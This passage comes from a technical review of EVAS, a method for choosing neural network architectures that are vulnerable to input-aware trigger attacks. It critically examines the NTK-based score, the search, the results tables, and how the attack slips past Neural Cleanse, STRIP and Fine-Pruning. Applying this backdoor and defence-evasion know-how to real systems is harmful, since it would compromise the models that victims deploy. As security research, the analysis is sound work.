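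A fixed pattern also requires some part of the network to recognise it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes hand-built detectors for this purpose. The NATS-Bench operations include no such detector, and a separate search for cells that respond to a fixed pattern failed, as a later section describes. Pang and colleagues add that a hand-built detector needs poisoned training data to activate it. This seems too strong, since the hand-built backdoor in the background section still worked after retraining on photographs of faces.

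Input-aware triggers shift most of the attack's computation from the architecture to the generator, which the attacker owns and can make as large as necessary. The architecture only has to respond to the images the generator produces.

### How the trigger generator works

Nguyen and Tran's generator is an encoder-decoder, a network that condenses an image and then expands it back to full size. Pang and colleagues use a version in which three stages each halve the width and height, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, while the number of values at each position grows to 128. Three more stages restore the original size. One network produces the pattern, with three colour values per pixel, and another produces the mask, with one value per pixel. The trigger formula from the background section then combines them with the image.

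A generator could settle on the same pattern for every image, which would just be a fixed trigger. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss for pairs of images $x$ and $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - z\|}{\|g(x) - g(z)\|},$$

where $g(x)$ is the trigger for $x$. If two different images get nearly the same trigger, the denominator is close to zero and the loss becomes very large.

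They also train the model to ignore triggers that belong to other images. During training, each image has a 10% chance of carrying its own trigger and the target label, and a 10% chance of carrying a different image's trigger while keeping its correct label. Otherwise it is unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 94.7%. When an image carried another image's trigger, the model still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time.

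These figures do not apply to EVAS. In Nguyen and Tran's attack, the attacker controls the whole training process and trains the classifier and the generator together, so the classifier learns to respond to the triggers. In EVAS, the classifier trains on clean images first, and the generator must then find triggers for a network that does not adapt to it.

An EVAS trigger is closer to an adversarial example than to a BadNets sticker, because the classifier has never learned a trigger and the generator exploits whatever the classifier learned from ordinary images. Nguyen and Tran note that input-aware triggers are hard to tell apart from adversarial noise. Unlike PGD, which computes each change from the gradients of the network under attack, a trained generator produces the change directly and needs no access to the victim's weights.

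### The attack objective

Let $\alpha$ stand for the architecture, $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $\vartheta$ for the generator's weights. The victim's training on clean data produces the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\alpha(x;\theta), y)\big].$$

The attacker's loss, as Pang and colleagues define it, has two parts, with $\lambda$ to balance them:

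$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\alpha, \vartheta) = C(\alpha) + \lambda\, T(\alpha, \vartheta).$$

$C(\alpha)$ is the trained classifier's average error on ordinary images, measured against their correct labels. $T(\alpha, \vartheta)$ is its average error on triggered images, measured against the target class $t$:

$$T(\alpha, \vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f_\alpha(x';\theta_\alpha),\, t)\big], \qquad x' = g(x;\vartheta),$$

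where $g(x;\vartheta)$ now means the image with its trigger already applied. An architecture counts as exploitable if some generator brings this loss below a threshold, which the paper does not specify.

The loss resembles the one for TrojanNN in the previous section. TrojanNN changes the trigger and the weights, but an EVAS attacker cannot change the weights and instead chooses the architecture and the generator.

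Minimising the loss directly would take a lot of computation. The weights $\theta_\alpha$ depend on the architecture, so any change to the cell requires retraining the classifier. The best generator depends on the classifier, so it must be retrained too. Pang and colleagues search about 4,000 candidates, which would mean training about 4,000 classifiers and 4,000 generators. They avoid this by using a training-free score based on the neural tangent kernel.

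### The neural tangent kernel

When a network trains on one image, its weights change, and its outputs for other images change as well. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one image affects another. For images $x$ and $z$ and a network with a single output, it is

$$\Theta(x, z) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would change if each weight increased slightly. If the gradients for images $x$ and $z$ point the same way, a small training step that raises the output for $z$ also raises it for $x$. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the output for $x$ almost unchanged.

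Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The kernel is useful in theory because it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide, so its value at the random starting weights determines the whole course of training.

For a batch of 32 images, the kernel is a table of 32 by 32 numbers. Such a table has 32 eigenvalues, and each belongs to one pattern of errors across the images. After $t$ training steps of size $\eta$, the pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has shrunk by a factor of

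$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}.$$

Errors with large eigenvalues disappear quickly and errors with small ones linger. Larger steps would speed everything up, but training becomes unstable if they are too large. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, put the limit at about $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. At that limit, the time it takes to remove the slowest error depends only on the condition number

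$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

Suppose one network has eigenvalues 8 and 2, for a condition number of 4, and another has eigenvalues 8 and 0.1, for a condition number of 80. Both can use a step size of about 2/8 = 0.25. The slow error falls to 1% of its original size after about 9 steps in the first network and about 184 in the second. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) states the general rule that a network is harder to train the more its learning speeds differ.

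Chen and colleagues searched for accurate architectures using the condition number and a second score, the number of regions of the input space where the network behaves linearly. Their CIFAR-10 search took half an hour on one GPU. On the NAS-Bench-201 cells, the condition number alone had a Kendall correlation of −0.42 with test accuracy. Kendall's correlation, written $\tau$, compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. A value of −0.42 means that the cell with the lower condition number was more accurate in about 71% of pairs. The cells with the lowest condition numbers often contained skip connections, a possible source of risk discussed in the previous section.

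### Measuring the generator's kernel

Chen and colleagues measure the kernel of the classifier, but EVAS measures the kernel of the trigger generator. Pang and colleagues connect the generator to a candidate classifier with random weights, treat the two as one network and compute how the classifier's outputs respond to the generator's weights:

$$\hat\Theta(\vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\theta}\left[\frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}\left(\frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}\right)^{\!\top}\right].$$

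The average runs over images and random draws of the classifier's weights, so the score reflects the architecture rather than one particular draw. The score is the condition number of this matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. If the eigenvalues are 8 and 2 with one architecture and 8 and 0.1 with another, the scores are 4 and 80. The architecture that scores 4 is the easier target, because a generator should learn to control it faster.

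The chain rule shows what the score depends on. If $x' = g(x;\vartheta)$ is the triggered image, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial x'}{\partial \vartheta}.$$

The factor $\partial x'/\partial \vartheta$ belongs to the generator, which has the same design for every candidate. Differences in score therefore come from $\partial f/\partial x'$, which measures how the untrained classifier's outputs change as the pixels change.

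Pang and colleagues cannot have computed exactly the formula they published. They define $f$ as a list of class probabilities, which add up to 1. If one probability rises, the others must fall by the same total amount, so one eigenvalue of the matrix is always zero. The condition number would then be infinite for every architecture, but the scores they report lie between 3 and 33. They probably used the raw class scores from before they are converted to probabilities, or a kernel between images like that of Chen and colleagues.

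A low score also leaves two gaps in the argument. The score describes a generator that learns against an untrained classifier, but the real target is already trained. It also estimates how easily an attacker can train a generator for a given network, not whether a finished generator still works after the victim retrains. Pang and colleagues write that their method explicitly makes the vulnerability insensitive to the starting weights, and they point to the attack loss, but that loss contains only one set of trained weights. Averaging the kernel over random weights makes the score more stable, but it doesn't test whether one generator works on many networks.

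### A check on 900 architectures

Pang and colleagues tested the score on 900 random architectures. For each one, they trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured its clean accuracy, then trained a generator against it and measured the attack success rate. Attacks succeeded more often on architectures with lower scores. Pang and colleagues call this correlation strong but give no coefficient for it. The score had little correlation with clean accuracy, which was between 80% and 95% for most architectures.

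The 2023 version adds a comparison with the classifier's own kernel. That kernel's condition number had a correlation of −0.385 with clean accuracy, close to the −0.42 that Chen and colleagues reported, but a correlation of only 0.100 with the attack success rate. The generator's kernel evidently contains information about vulnerability that the classifier's kernel lacks.

This comparison does not support the previous section's explanation that architectures which learn fast are easier to attack. If that explanation held here, classifiers with low condition numbers should have had high attack success rates, but the correlation is very weak and in the opposite direction. The comparison covers only input-aware triggers on cleanly trained networks, so fast learning could still matter for TrojanNN, which retrains the network on triggered images.

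More vulnerable architectures tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.390 between attack success rate and clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between handling ordinary images and handling triggered ones in the same model. This explanation does not fit their experiment, because the classifier never trains on triggered images. The correlation is a problem for the attacker because the EVAS score does not include accuracy. The attacker has to check each result's accuracy afterwards and discard any architecture that a victim would reject.

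### The evolutionary search

The 2022 preprint calls the search a genetic algorithm, and the 2023 paper calls it a variant of regularized evolution, an established NAS method. The search uses the NATS-Bench cells from the background section and starts with a pool of 50 random cells, each with its score. In every round, the program draws ten cells at random and picks the one with the lowest score. It copies that cell, replaces one of the copy's six operations at random and computes the new score. The altered copy replaces the oldest cell in the pool. After 4,000 rounds, the search returns the best cell.

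Suppose the best of the ten cells has a score of 5 and a 3-by-3 convolution from node 0 to node 1. The program might replace the convolution with average pooling. Each cell stays in the pool for 50 rounds and takes part in about ten draws. If the new cell's score rises to 12, it will seldom be the best in a draw and will probably leave the pool without descendants. If the score falls to 4, the cell will win many of its draws and its descendants will spread through the pool.

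Removing the oldest cell instead of the worst one helps because the scores are noisy. A cell may score low because of a lucky draw of random weights, but it still leaves the pool after 50 rounds, and its descendants need low scores of their own to survive. The printed algorithm has a small flaw. It records only the position of the best cell in the pool, where a later cell can overwrite it, so a working program has to keep a copy of the best cell.

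The experiment does not show that the attacker needs evolutionary search. The search computes about 4,050 scores in a space with only 6,466 distinct cells, so an attacker could score every cell with little more effort. Evolution would matter in a much larger space, such as the one DARTS uses, where scoring every candidate is impossible.

### The reliability of the score

Pang and colleagues also took one cell that EVAS had found, varied its operations on two connections (0 to 1 and 0 to 3), and measured all 25 combinations on CIFAR-10. The table gives the four cells with the lowest scores and the four with the highest.

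| Score | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.48 (the EVAS cell) | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| 3.68 | 46.8% | 92.0% |
| 4.22 | 53.8% | 91.0% |
| 4.49 | 62.4% | 92.9% |
| 20.51 | 50.7% | 92.5% |
| 21.89 | 32.7% | 93.2% |
| 23.35 | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| 32.61 | 43.1% | 92.4% |

The cell with the lowest score is the most vulnerable of the 25. But the success rate is 35 percentage points lower for the cell that scores 3.68, which is also less vulnerable than a cell that scores 20.51. In 205 of the 300 pairs of cells, the cell with the lower score has the higher success rate, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of −0.37. On average, the score separates easy targets from hard ones, but it ranks similar candidates poorly.

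Studies of kernel scores as predictors of accuracy have found the same weakness, though none measures the generator's kernel, so they bear on EVAS only indirectly. The most relevant, *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2022), divided the NAS-Bench-201 cells into ten bands by accuracy. Within most bands, the correlation between score and accuracy varied a lot with the choice of cells. The score may therefore give little guidance to a search that has already reached good candidates. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) defends noisy estimates of the condition number because architecture search mainly needs them to discard very poor candidates, but EVAS uses the score for the harder task of picking a single winner.

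The choice of search space matters even more. Mok and colleagues reproduced Chen and colleagues' result on NAS-Bench-201, which has the same cells as the space that EVAS searches. On five other spaces, including the DARTS space, the absolute correlation between condition number and accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.16. Pang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the kernel predicts trainability, although Mok and colleagues conclude that the kernel at random weights may not be good enough for choosing architectures.

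Kernel scores also predict accuracy poorly for vision transformers. In *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformers*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) tested four kernel scores on 100 architectures from each of two transformer spaces. The correlations with accuracy were between −0.05 and 0.07 for pure transformers and at most 0.14 for hybrids with convolutions. On NAS-Bench-201, the condition number's correlation with accuracy was above 0.5. EVAS has been tested only on NAS-Bench-201, the space where kernel scores are known to work best.

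A likely reason for the failures is that real networks are not infinitely wide, so their kernels change during training. Mok and colleagues found that the kernel quickly became less like its initial form in the first rounds of training. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested the theory's predictions in three areas, one of them optimisation, and found that they did not hold for practical networks of realistic width. This is a particular concern for EVAS because it computes its score from an untrained classifier.

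Training a network briefly before scoring it helps predict its accuracy. Mok and colleagues propose a different kernel score that also uses the image labels. After one pass over the training data, its correlation with final accuracy on the five difficult spaces was 0.31 to 0.42. An attacker might improve the EVAS score in a similar way by training each candidate briefly before measuring the generator's kernel, though the search would take longer.

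Measuring the condition number adds some noise. *MONAS* (2024) reports that the number of images in the batch affects how well the condition number ranks architectures, with little improvement beyond 32 images. It also found that the ratio worked best with the third-smallest eigenvalue instead of the smallest. However, Mok and colleagues found the condition number fairly robust to different ways of choosing the random weights, while two other kernel scores became almost useless when the weights were chosen in one of those ways.

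Vulnerability may also be harder to predict than accuracy. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 training-free scores on all the distinct NAS-Bench-201 cells, though the kernel's condition number was not one of them. For CIFAR-10, the most useful single score explained 84% of the variation in clean accuracy. For accuracy under a weak PGD attack, the most useful single score predicted worse than guessing the average for every cell. All 15 scores together explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy and 65% under PGD. These results make it less plausible that one number could accurately predict a trigger generator's success.

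Some evidence supports fitting the kernel to the attack. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained all the distinct NAS-Bench-201 cells on adversarial examples. Kernel scores computed on attacked images predicted the results better than scores computed on ordinary images. But clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD ranked these networks almost identically (rank correlation 0.985). A score that predicted one would also predict the other, so the result does not show that a kernel can predict vulnerability separately from clean accuracy.

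An attacker can still use an unreliable score by training the ten or twenty lowest-scoring candidates after the search, building a generator for each and publishing the architecture that works best. Among the 25 cells above, the attacker would have found the most vulnerable one by training only the two with the lowest scores. In a space where the score is less informative, the attacker would have to train more candidates to find an equally good target.

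## What the steered architectures did in tests

In every comparison of attack success rates that Pang and colleagues published, trigger attacks succeeded more often on the architecture found by EVAS than on ResNet-18 or either of two random architectures. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time even when the classifier had new weights that the attacker had never seen, so the weakness seems to depend on the architecture. It is less clear whether the weakness should be called a backdoor, because similar attacks also work fairly well on ordinary networks.

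### Attacking the attacker's own model

Pang and colleagues ran their main tests with a single cell that EVAS had found on CIFAR-10. They compared it with ResNet-18 and with two random cells from the NATS-Bench space, Random I and Random II. As in their check on 900 architectures, they trained a separate generator against each cleanly trained classifier. They repeated the test with the same cells on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet16, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Their 2022 preprint reported the same figures.

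| Dataset | Measure | EVAS | ResNet-18 | Random I | Random II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 81.51% | 59.73% | 53.21% | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 94.26% | 96.10% | 91.91% | 92.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack success | 60.97% | 53.53% | 42.41% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 71.54% | 78.10% | 67.09% | 67.15% |
| ImageNet16 | Attack success | 55.83% | 42.28% | 37.45% | 32.15% |
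| ImageNet16 | Clean accuracy | 45.92% | 47.62% | 39.33% | 39.48% |

The EVAS cell is the most vulnerable network on all three datasets. Its accuracy is lower than ResNet-18's by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than two points on the other two. But a victim who wanted a cell from this search space would have little reason to reject it, because the best cell in the space is only slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 94.7% according to Jung and colleagues.

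Success rates are lower on the datasets with more classes, but so is the rate expected by chance, which is about 10% for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.8% for ImageNet16.

Pang and colleagues infer from the consistent ranking that the vulnerability probably comes from the architecture rather than a particular dataset. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the vulnerability is a backdoor, because an architecture's ordinary weakness to adversarial examples can evidently persist across datasets too. Wu and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of their adversarially trained cells was also very similar across these three datasets.

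### Retraining from scratch

Only retraining from scratch matches the case of an attacker who supplies just the architecture. For this test, Pang and colleagues kept each generator fixed and retrained the classifier from new random weights on clean data.

| Dataset | Measure | EVAS | ResNet-18 | Random I | Random II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Success after retraining | 64.57% | 31.15% | 39.72% | 45.02% |
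| CIFAR-10 | Drop in points | 16.9 | 28.6 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Success after retraining | 49.47% | 44.39% | 35.80% | 39.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Drop in points | 11.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 7.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the EVAS cell leads the other networks by 20 to 33 points. This is the paper's best evidence that someone who controls only the architecture can gain some control over the victim's model.

The drops in success rate after retraining do not support another claim by Pang and colleagues, that architecture-level backdoors are inherently less affected by retraining. On CIFAR-10, the EVAS cell lost less than ResNet-18 but more than either random cell. On CIFAR-100, it lost the most of all four networks, both in points and as a share of its starting value (19%, against 16% to 17% for the others). Its success rate after retraining is higher mainly because it started higher.

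Hand-built architectural backdoors survive much better. Childress and colleagues report that one by Langford and colleagues still succeeded 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean ImageNet data, while the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

The retraining test may also be easier for the attacker than a real attack, because a real victim may have private data that differ from the attacker's. Pang and colleagues do not report retraining results for ImageNet16.

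In three of the eight cases, the clean accuracy after retraining matches the earlier one to the second decimal place. Networks trained from different random weights would rarely agree so closely, so Pang and colleagues may have carried some accuracies over from the first test. This would not affect the success rates.

### Fine-tuning on clean and poisoned data

Some victims would keep the attacker's weights and fine-tune them. In Pang and colleagues' test, 50 passes over clean CIFAR-10 data lowered the attack's success rate from 81.5% to 74.4% on the EVAS cell and from 59.7% to 53.9% on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell to 53.5% on the EVAS cell and 50.4% on ResNet-18.

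Pang and colleagues call the effect of fine-tuning marginal for all the architectures, but Random II is a clear exception on CIFAR-100, where the success rate fell from 47.2% to 25.4%. Replacing all its weights had only lowered the rate to 39.2%. It would be strange for a light adjustment to protect a network better than starting again, so chance may have played a part. The fine-tuning itself also worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where it lowered every network's clean accuracy by four to six points.

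Poisoned data had a much larger effect. Pang and colleagues added triggered images to the fine-tuning data. When these made up 0.01% of the data, the success rate on the EVAS cell reached about 100% and clean accuracy stayed the same. That share would be five images if the fine-tuning data were the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000.

The EVAS paper concludes that data poisoning can greatly strengthen an architecture-level backdoor, but it shows this only for the EVAS cell. Before any poisoning, the generator could already control how the model classified about three quarters of the images, and a few poisoned images might have a similar effect on ResNet-18. An attacker who can poison the victim's data also has more power than the threat model allows.

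### Three standard defences

Neural Cleanse checks whether a class needs an unusually small pattern. It takes the difference between the size of the class's pattern and the median across classes, then divides it by the typical deviation. If the median is 60 pixels and the typical deviation is 15, a class that needs only 12 pixels scores 3.2. A score above 2 marks a class as suspicious. The target class of the EVAS model scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.62 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on ImageNet16. These low scores are expected, since input-aware triggers have no common pattern to find.

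STRIP examines each image that a user submits. It blends the image with various clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and an even split over ten classes has an entropy of 3.3. A fixed trigger such as a BadNets sticker often still works after blending, so the model keeps predicting the target class and the entropy stays low. An input-aware trigger suits only its own image, and blending tends to break it. STRIP's scores for separating triggered images from clean ones were between 0.49 and 0.51 on the three datasets, where 0.5 is the result of guessing.

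In the published paper, Pang and colleagues also ran the same defences against generator attacks on ResNet-18 and the random cells. Neural Cleanse scored those models between 1.11 and 1.51, and STRIP again did no better than guessing. They conclude that the attacks evade these defences mainly because the triggers are input-aware. An attacker would therefore get past both defences with an ordinary architecture too.

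Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the network. It is based on the assumption that a backdoor occupies these spare neurons. That is plausible when a network has learned a trigger from poisoned data, but a network trained only on clean images has had no trigger to learn. Pang and colleagues also suggest that each input-aware trigger may activate different neurons, and that the vulnerability may be spread over the whole network.

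| Dataset | EVAS before | EVAS after Fine-Pruning | ResNet-18 before | ResNet-18 after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.51% | 72.56% | 59.73% | 50.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.97% | 54.55% | 53.53% | 38.54% |
| ImageNet16 | 55.83% | 32.57% | 42.28% | 27.59% |

The EVAS paper's claim that Fine-Pruning affected the EVAS cell even less than ResNet-18 holds only for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 both networks lost about nine points, and on ImageNet16 the EVAS cell lost 23 points while ResNet-18 lost 15. Pruning seems to have contributed little on CIFAR-10, since fine-tuning alone brought the EVAS cell down to 74.4%.

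### The shortcut hypothesis

Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of 1-by-1 and 3-by-3 convolutions create "shortcuts" in the architecture that recognise trigger patterns, but they leave the causes to later work. In their survey, Childress and colleagues go further, writing that EVAS selects architectures with a dormant shortcut that a specific trigger pattern activates, and that this hard-wired branch survives retraining. The EVAS paper does not establish that such a branch exists. The cell consists of a skip connection and five ordinary convolutions, and the trigger differs for every image.

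The evidence for shortcuts comes from 32 variants of the EVAS cell. Pang and colleagues kept the skip connection from node 0 to node 3 and tried every combination of the two convolution sizes on the other five connections ($2^5 = 32$). The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 48.5% to 87.1%, while clean accuracy ranged only from 91.7% to 94.7%.

Most of the variants are not unusually vulnerable. Their average success rate is 60.0%, almost the same as ResNet-18's 59.7%. Of the 32 variants, 30 are below 70%, and the other two reach 79.7% and 87.1%. The next table shows the effect of changing the size of one convolution in the most vulnerable variant.

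| Change to the most vulnerable variant | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 87.05% |
| Node 0 to 1: 1-by-1 instead of 3-by-3 | 52.56% |
| Node 0 to 2: 3-by-3 instead of 1-by-1 | 59.88% |
| Node 1 to 2: 3-by-3 instead of 1-by-1 | 57.20% |
| Node 1 to 3: 3-by-3 instead of 1-by-1 | 48.46% |
| Node 2 to 3: 1-by-1 instead of 3-by-3 | 53.97% |

Any one of the five changes removes at least 27 points, and one of them produces the least vulnerable variant of all. But averaged over all 32 variants, no connection has a large effect. The largest is 5.4 points, from the size of the convolution from node 1 to node 3.

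This pattern fits the idea that the vulnerability needs a specific combination, but it does not show that the combination forms a path that recognises triggers. If such a path ran through two or three connections, changes elsewhere in the cell should matter less. A direct test would cut individual connections in the trained network and check whether the attack's success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy stays high, much as Yang and colleagues did with the skip connections of a poisoned ResNet. Pang and colleagues report no such test.

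The Grad-CAM heatmaps, which mark the image regions that most influence a prediction, are also hard to explain by a single shortcut. They highlighted different features in two triggered images that the model assigned to the same target class. On 100 clean images, the EVAS cell's heatmaps overlapped with those of the random cells by about 60%, nearly as much as the random cells' heatmaps overlapped with each other (64%). The EVAS cell is therefore hard to identify from its heatmaps on clean images.

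### Variation between runs

Neither version of the paper reports repeated runs, standard deviations or error bars. Each success rate is a single number, and the comparison group contains only three networks.

The paper seems to include two cells twice by accident. The EVAS cell should be one of the 32 variants, and only the most vulnerable variant has the same clean accuracy (94.26%). That variant's success rate is 87.1%, while the EVAS cell's is 81.5% in the main results. If they are the same cell, the variant with a 1-by-1 convolution from node 0 to node 1 should also be among the 25 cells described in the previous section. Its success rate is 52.6% in one list and 46.8% in the other. If both matches are right, results can differ by about six percentage points between runs.

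The EVAS cell's lead after retraining on CIFAR-10 is much larger than that. Its lead over ResNet-18 after retraining on CIFAR-100 is only 5.1 points, which could be due to chance.

A more serious possibility is that the peak at 81.5% or 87.1% comes from one lucky set of weights rather than from the cell. The identical clean accuracy suggests that both figures come from the same trained classifier, so the repeat would not rule this out. In the retraining test, which used new weights and the old generator, the success rate on the EVAS cell was 64.6%, higher than the average for the 32 variants, even though each of those faced a generator trained against it. The cell is therefore probably more vulnerable than most of its neighbours, but measuring by how much would take several classifiers, each with its own generator.

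### Similar weaknesses in ordinary networks

The main objection to calling EVAS a backdoor attack is that a generator also worked against ResNet-18, a comparison model that nobody had selected for its weaknesses or trained on poisoned data. The generator pushed 59.7% of CIFAR-10 images into the target class, nearly three quarters of the rate for the EVAS cell. EVAS may only find architectures with more of a weakness that all image classifiers share.

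Research on clean models supports this view. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 published models trained normally on clean data. They found 315 working triggers, at least one in every model, and called them natural backdoors. For example, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one class.

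They found these triggers by leaving the network unchanged and solving

$$\min_{\vartheta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(g(x;\vartheta)),\, t)\big] + \lambda k \left(\frac{d}{\beta}\right)^{b}.$$

The expected error is the same as $T$ in the EVAS objective. The other term limits the size of the trigger. In it, $d$ is the number of changed pixels, $\beta$ is the permitted number, and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ are constants. With $b$ above 1, the penalty grows quickly as the trigger approaches the limit. An EVAS attacker solves much the same problem after choosing the architecture.

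Tao and colleagues tested eleven kinds of trigger on 20 CIFAR-10 models, among them input-aware triggers of the type EVAS uses.

| Network family | Models | Success of input-aware triggers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 66.6% to 82.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 66.4% |
| ResNet | 5 | 44.6% to 57.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 | 45.3% to 54.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 3 | 43.7% to 52.3% |
| RepVGG | 1 | 49.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | 1 | 46.6% |
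| Inception-v3 | 1 | 37.5% |

The most vulnerable model, a hand-designed VGG-13, has about the same success rate as the EVAS cell. The comparison is rough because Tao and colleagues report the highest rate among five or six target classes and used their own limits on trigger size. ResNet-18, the one network in both studies, had a success rate of 50.0% in Tao and colleagues' test and 59.7% in Pang and colleagues' test.

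The table also suggests that the architecture matters for this kind of trigger. The average success rate is 75% for the VGG models and 51% for the ResNet models, although VGG has no skip connections, which earlier sections discussed as a possible source of risk. Training matters too, since two separately trained copies of VGG-11 had success rates of 77.5% and 66.6%.

Triggers found in clean models can also work on other networks. Tao and colleagues built triggers against three CIFAR-10 models (a VGG-13, a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet) and tested them on five models with other architectures. Most had a success rate above 70%, and the weakest changed about half of the predictions on some models. Most success rates were therefore at least as good as the 64.6% that EVAS achieved after retraining, and the attacker needed no influence over the target's architecture. However, these triggers were of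 different kinds, and Tao and colleagues tuned them on three models at once. An EVAS attacker could presumably also do better by training the generator against several copies of the cell.

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset, and that architecture and training procedure matter less. They suspect that different networks learn the same superficial features from the same images, and that triggers exploit those features.

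This account also suggests another reason the defences fail. STRIP did poorly against natural triggers in 20 ImageNet models. For one broad class of triggers that worked on any image, it let through at least 20% of the triggered images on all but three models. Fine-Pruning removed hardly any natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues argue that a natural trigger uses features the network needs for its normal work, so the model contains nothing foreign to detect or remove. The same reasoning applies to EVAS, whose victim trains on clean data.

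### Backdoor or adversarial example?

Whether EVAS counts as a backdoor attack depends partly on the definition. Tao and colleagues count a weakness as a backdoor if four conditions hold:

- the model is accurate on ordinary inputs
- triggered inputs go to the target class
- the same transformation works on most inputs
- a person would still classify the triggered image as before

Their definition does not require anyone to have planted the weakness. A trained generator counts as one transformation even though it changes each image differently, so an EVAS attack can meet the first three conditions. Pang and colleagues show sample images but do not measure the fourth condition. Their published settings also give no limit on how much of an image the trigger may cover, and a large enough change works on any network. When Tao and colleagues covered half of each image with part of an image from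 another class, the attack succeeded 99.95% of the time on average.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) built much the same tool in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* and called it an adversarial attack. Their generator computes a separate change for each image to push that image towards a chosen class. When trained with a VGG-19, it succeeded on 32.6% of ImageNet images against a WideResNet, which has a different architecture. In their terms, EVAS searches for architectures that are vulnerable to a targeted adversarial generator.

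Research on adversarial examples would also predict some success after retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) measured how often adversarial examples carry over between copies of one network with different random starting weights, and found that larger changes to the image carried over more often. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found success rates close to 100% between shallower and deeper versions of the same design, but often much lower between different designs. Those attacks only had to cause some mistake. Forcing a particular mistake on another network is harder, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still describes it as challenging. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites two studies in which attacks on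 similar architectures produced similar changes to the image. A generator trained on one copy of a cell should therefore work to some extent on another copy, whether or not the cell contains a shortcut.

Anyone who knows an architecture published by EVAS can train a generator to exploit its weakness. In this respect the weakness resembles adversarial examples, which anyone with access to a model can look for, more than a backdoor, which is supposed to be a secret that only the attacker can exploit. But ordinary backdoors may not be secret either. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, built working triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original trigger or seeing the training data. They argue that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, since anyone with access to it can attack it.

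The best argument for EVAS is that the attacker's choice of architecture made a measurable difference. Pang and colleagues treated all four networks in the same way, and after retraining on CIFAR-10 the EVAS cell was 20 to 33 points more vulnerable than the rest. The attacker's choice leaves the victim worse off, whatever the mechanism is called. Attackers also plausibly have room to make such a choice, because cells can differ widely in robustness. When Jung and colleagues tested cells with a weak version of APGD, an adaptive form of PGD, those from ordinary searches for clean accuracy were 18% to 19% accurate under attack, while the most robust cell was 54% accurate.

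Those measurements could also help to settle the dispute, because they cover every distinct cell in the space, including the EVAS cell and its 32 variants. If the cells most vulnerable to the generator were also the weakest against PGD and APGD, EVAS would probably be selecting for general fragility. If the EVAS cell had average robustness, the case for a more specific weakness would be stronger. That result is possible, because Jung and colleagues found that different attacks rank the architectures differently.

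## Why searching for a fixed trigger failed

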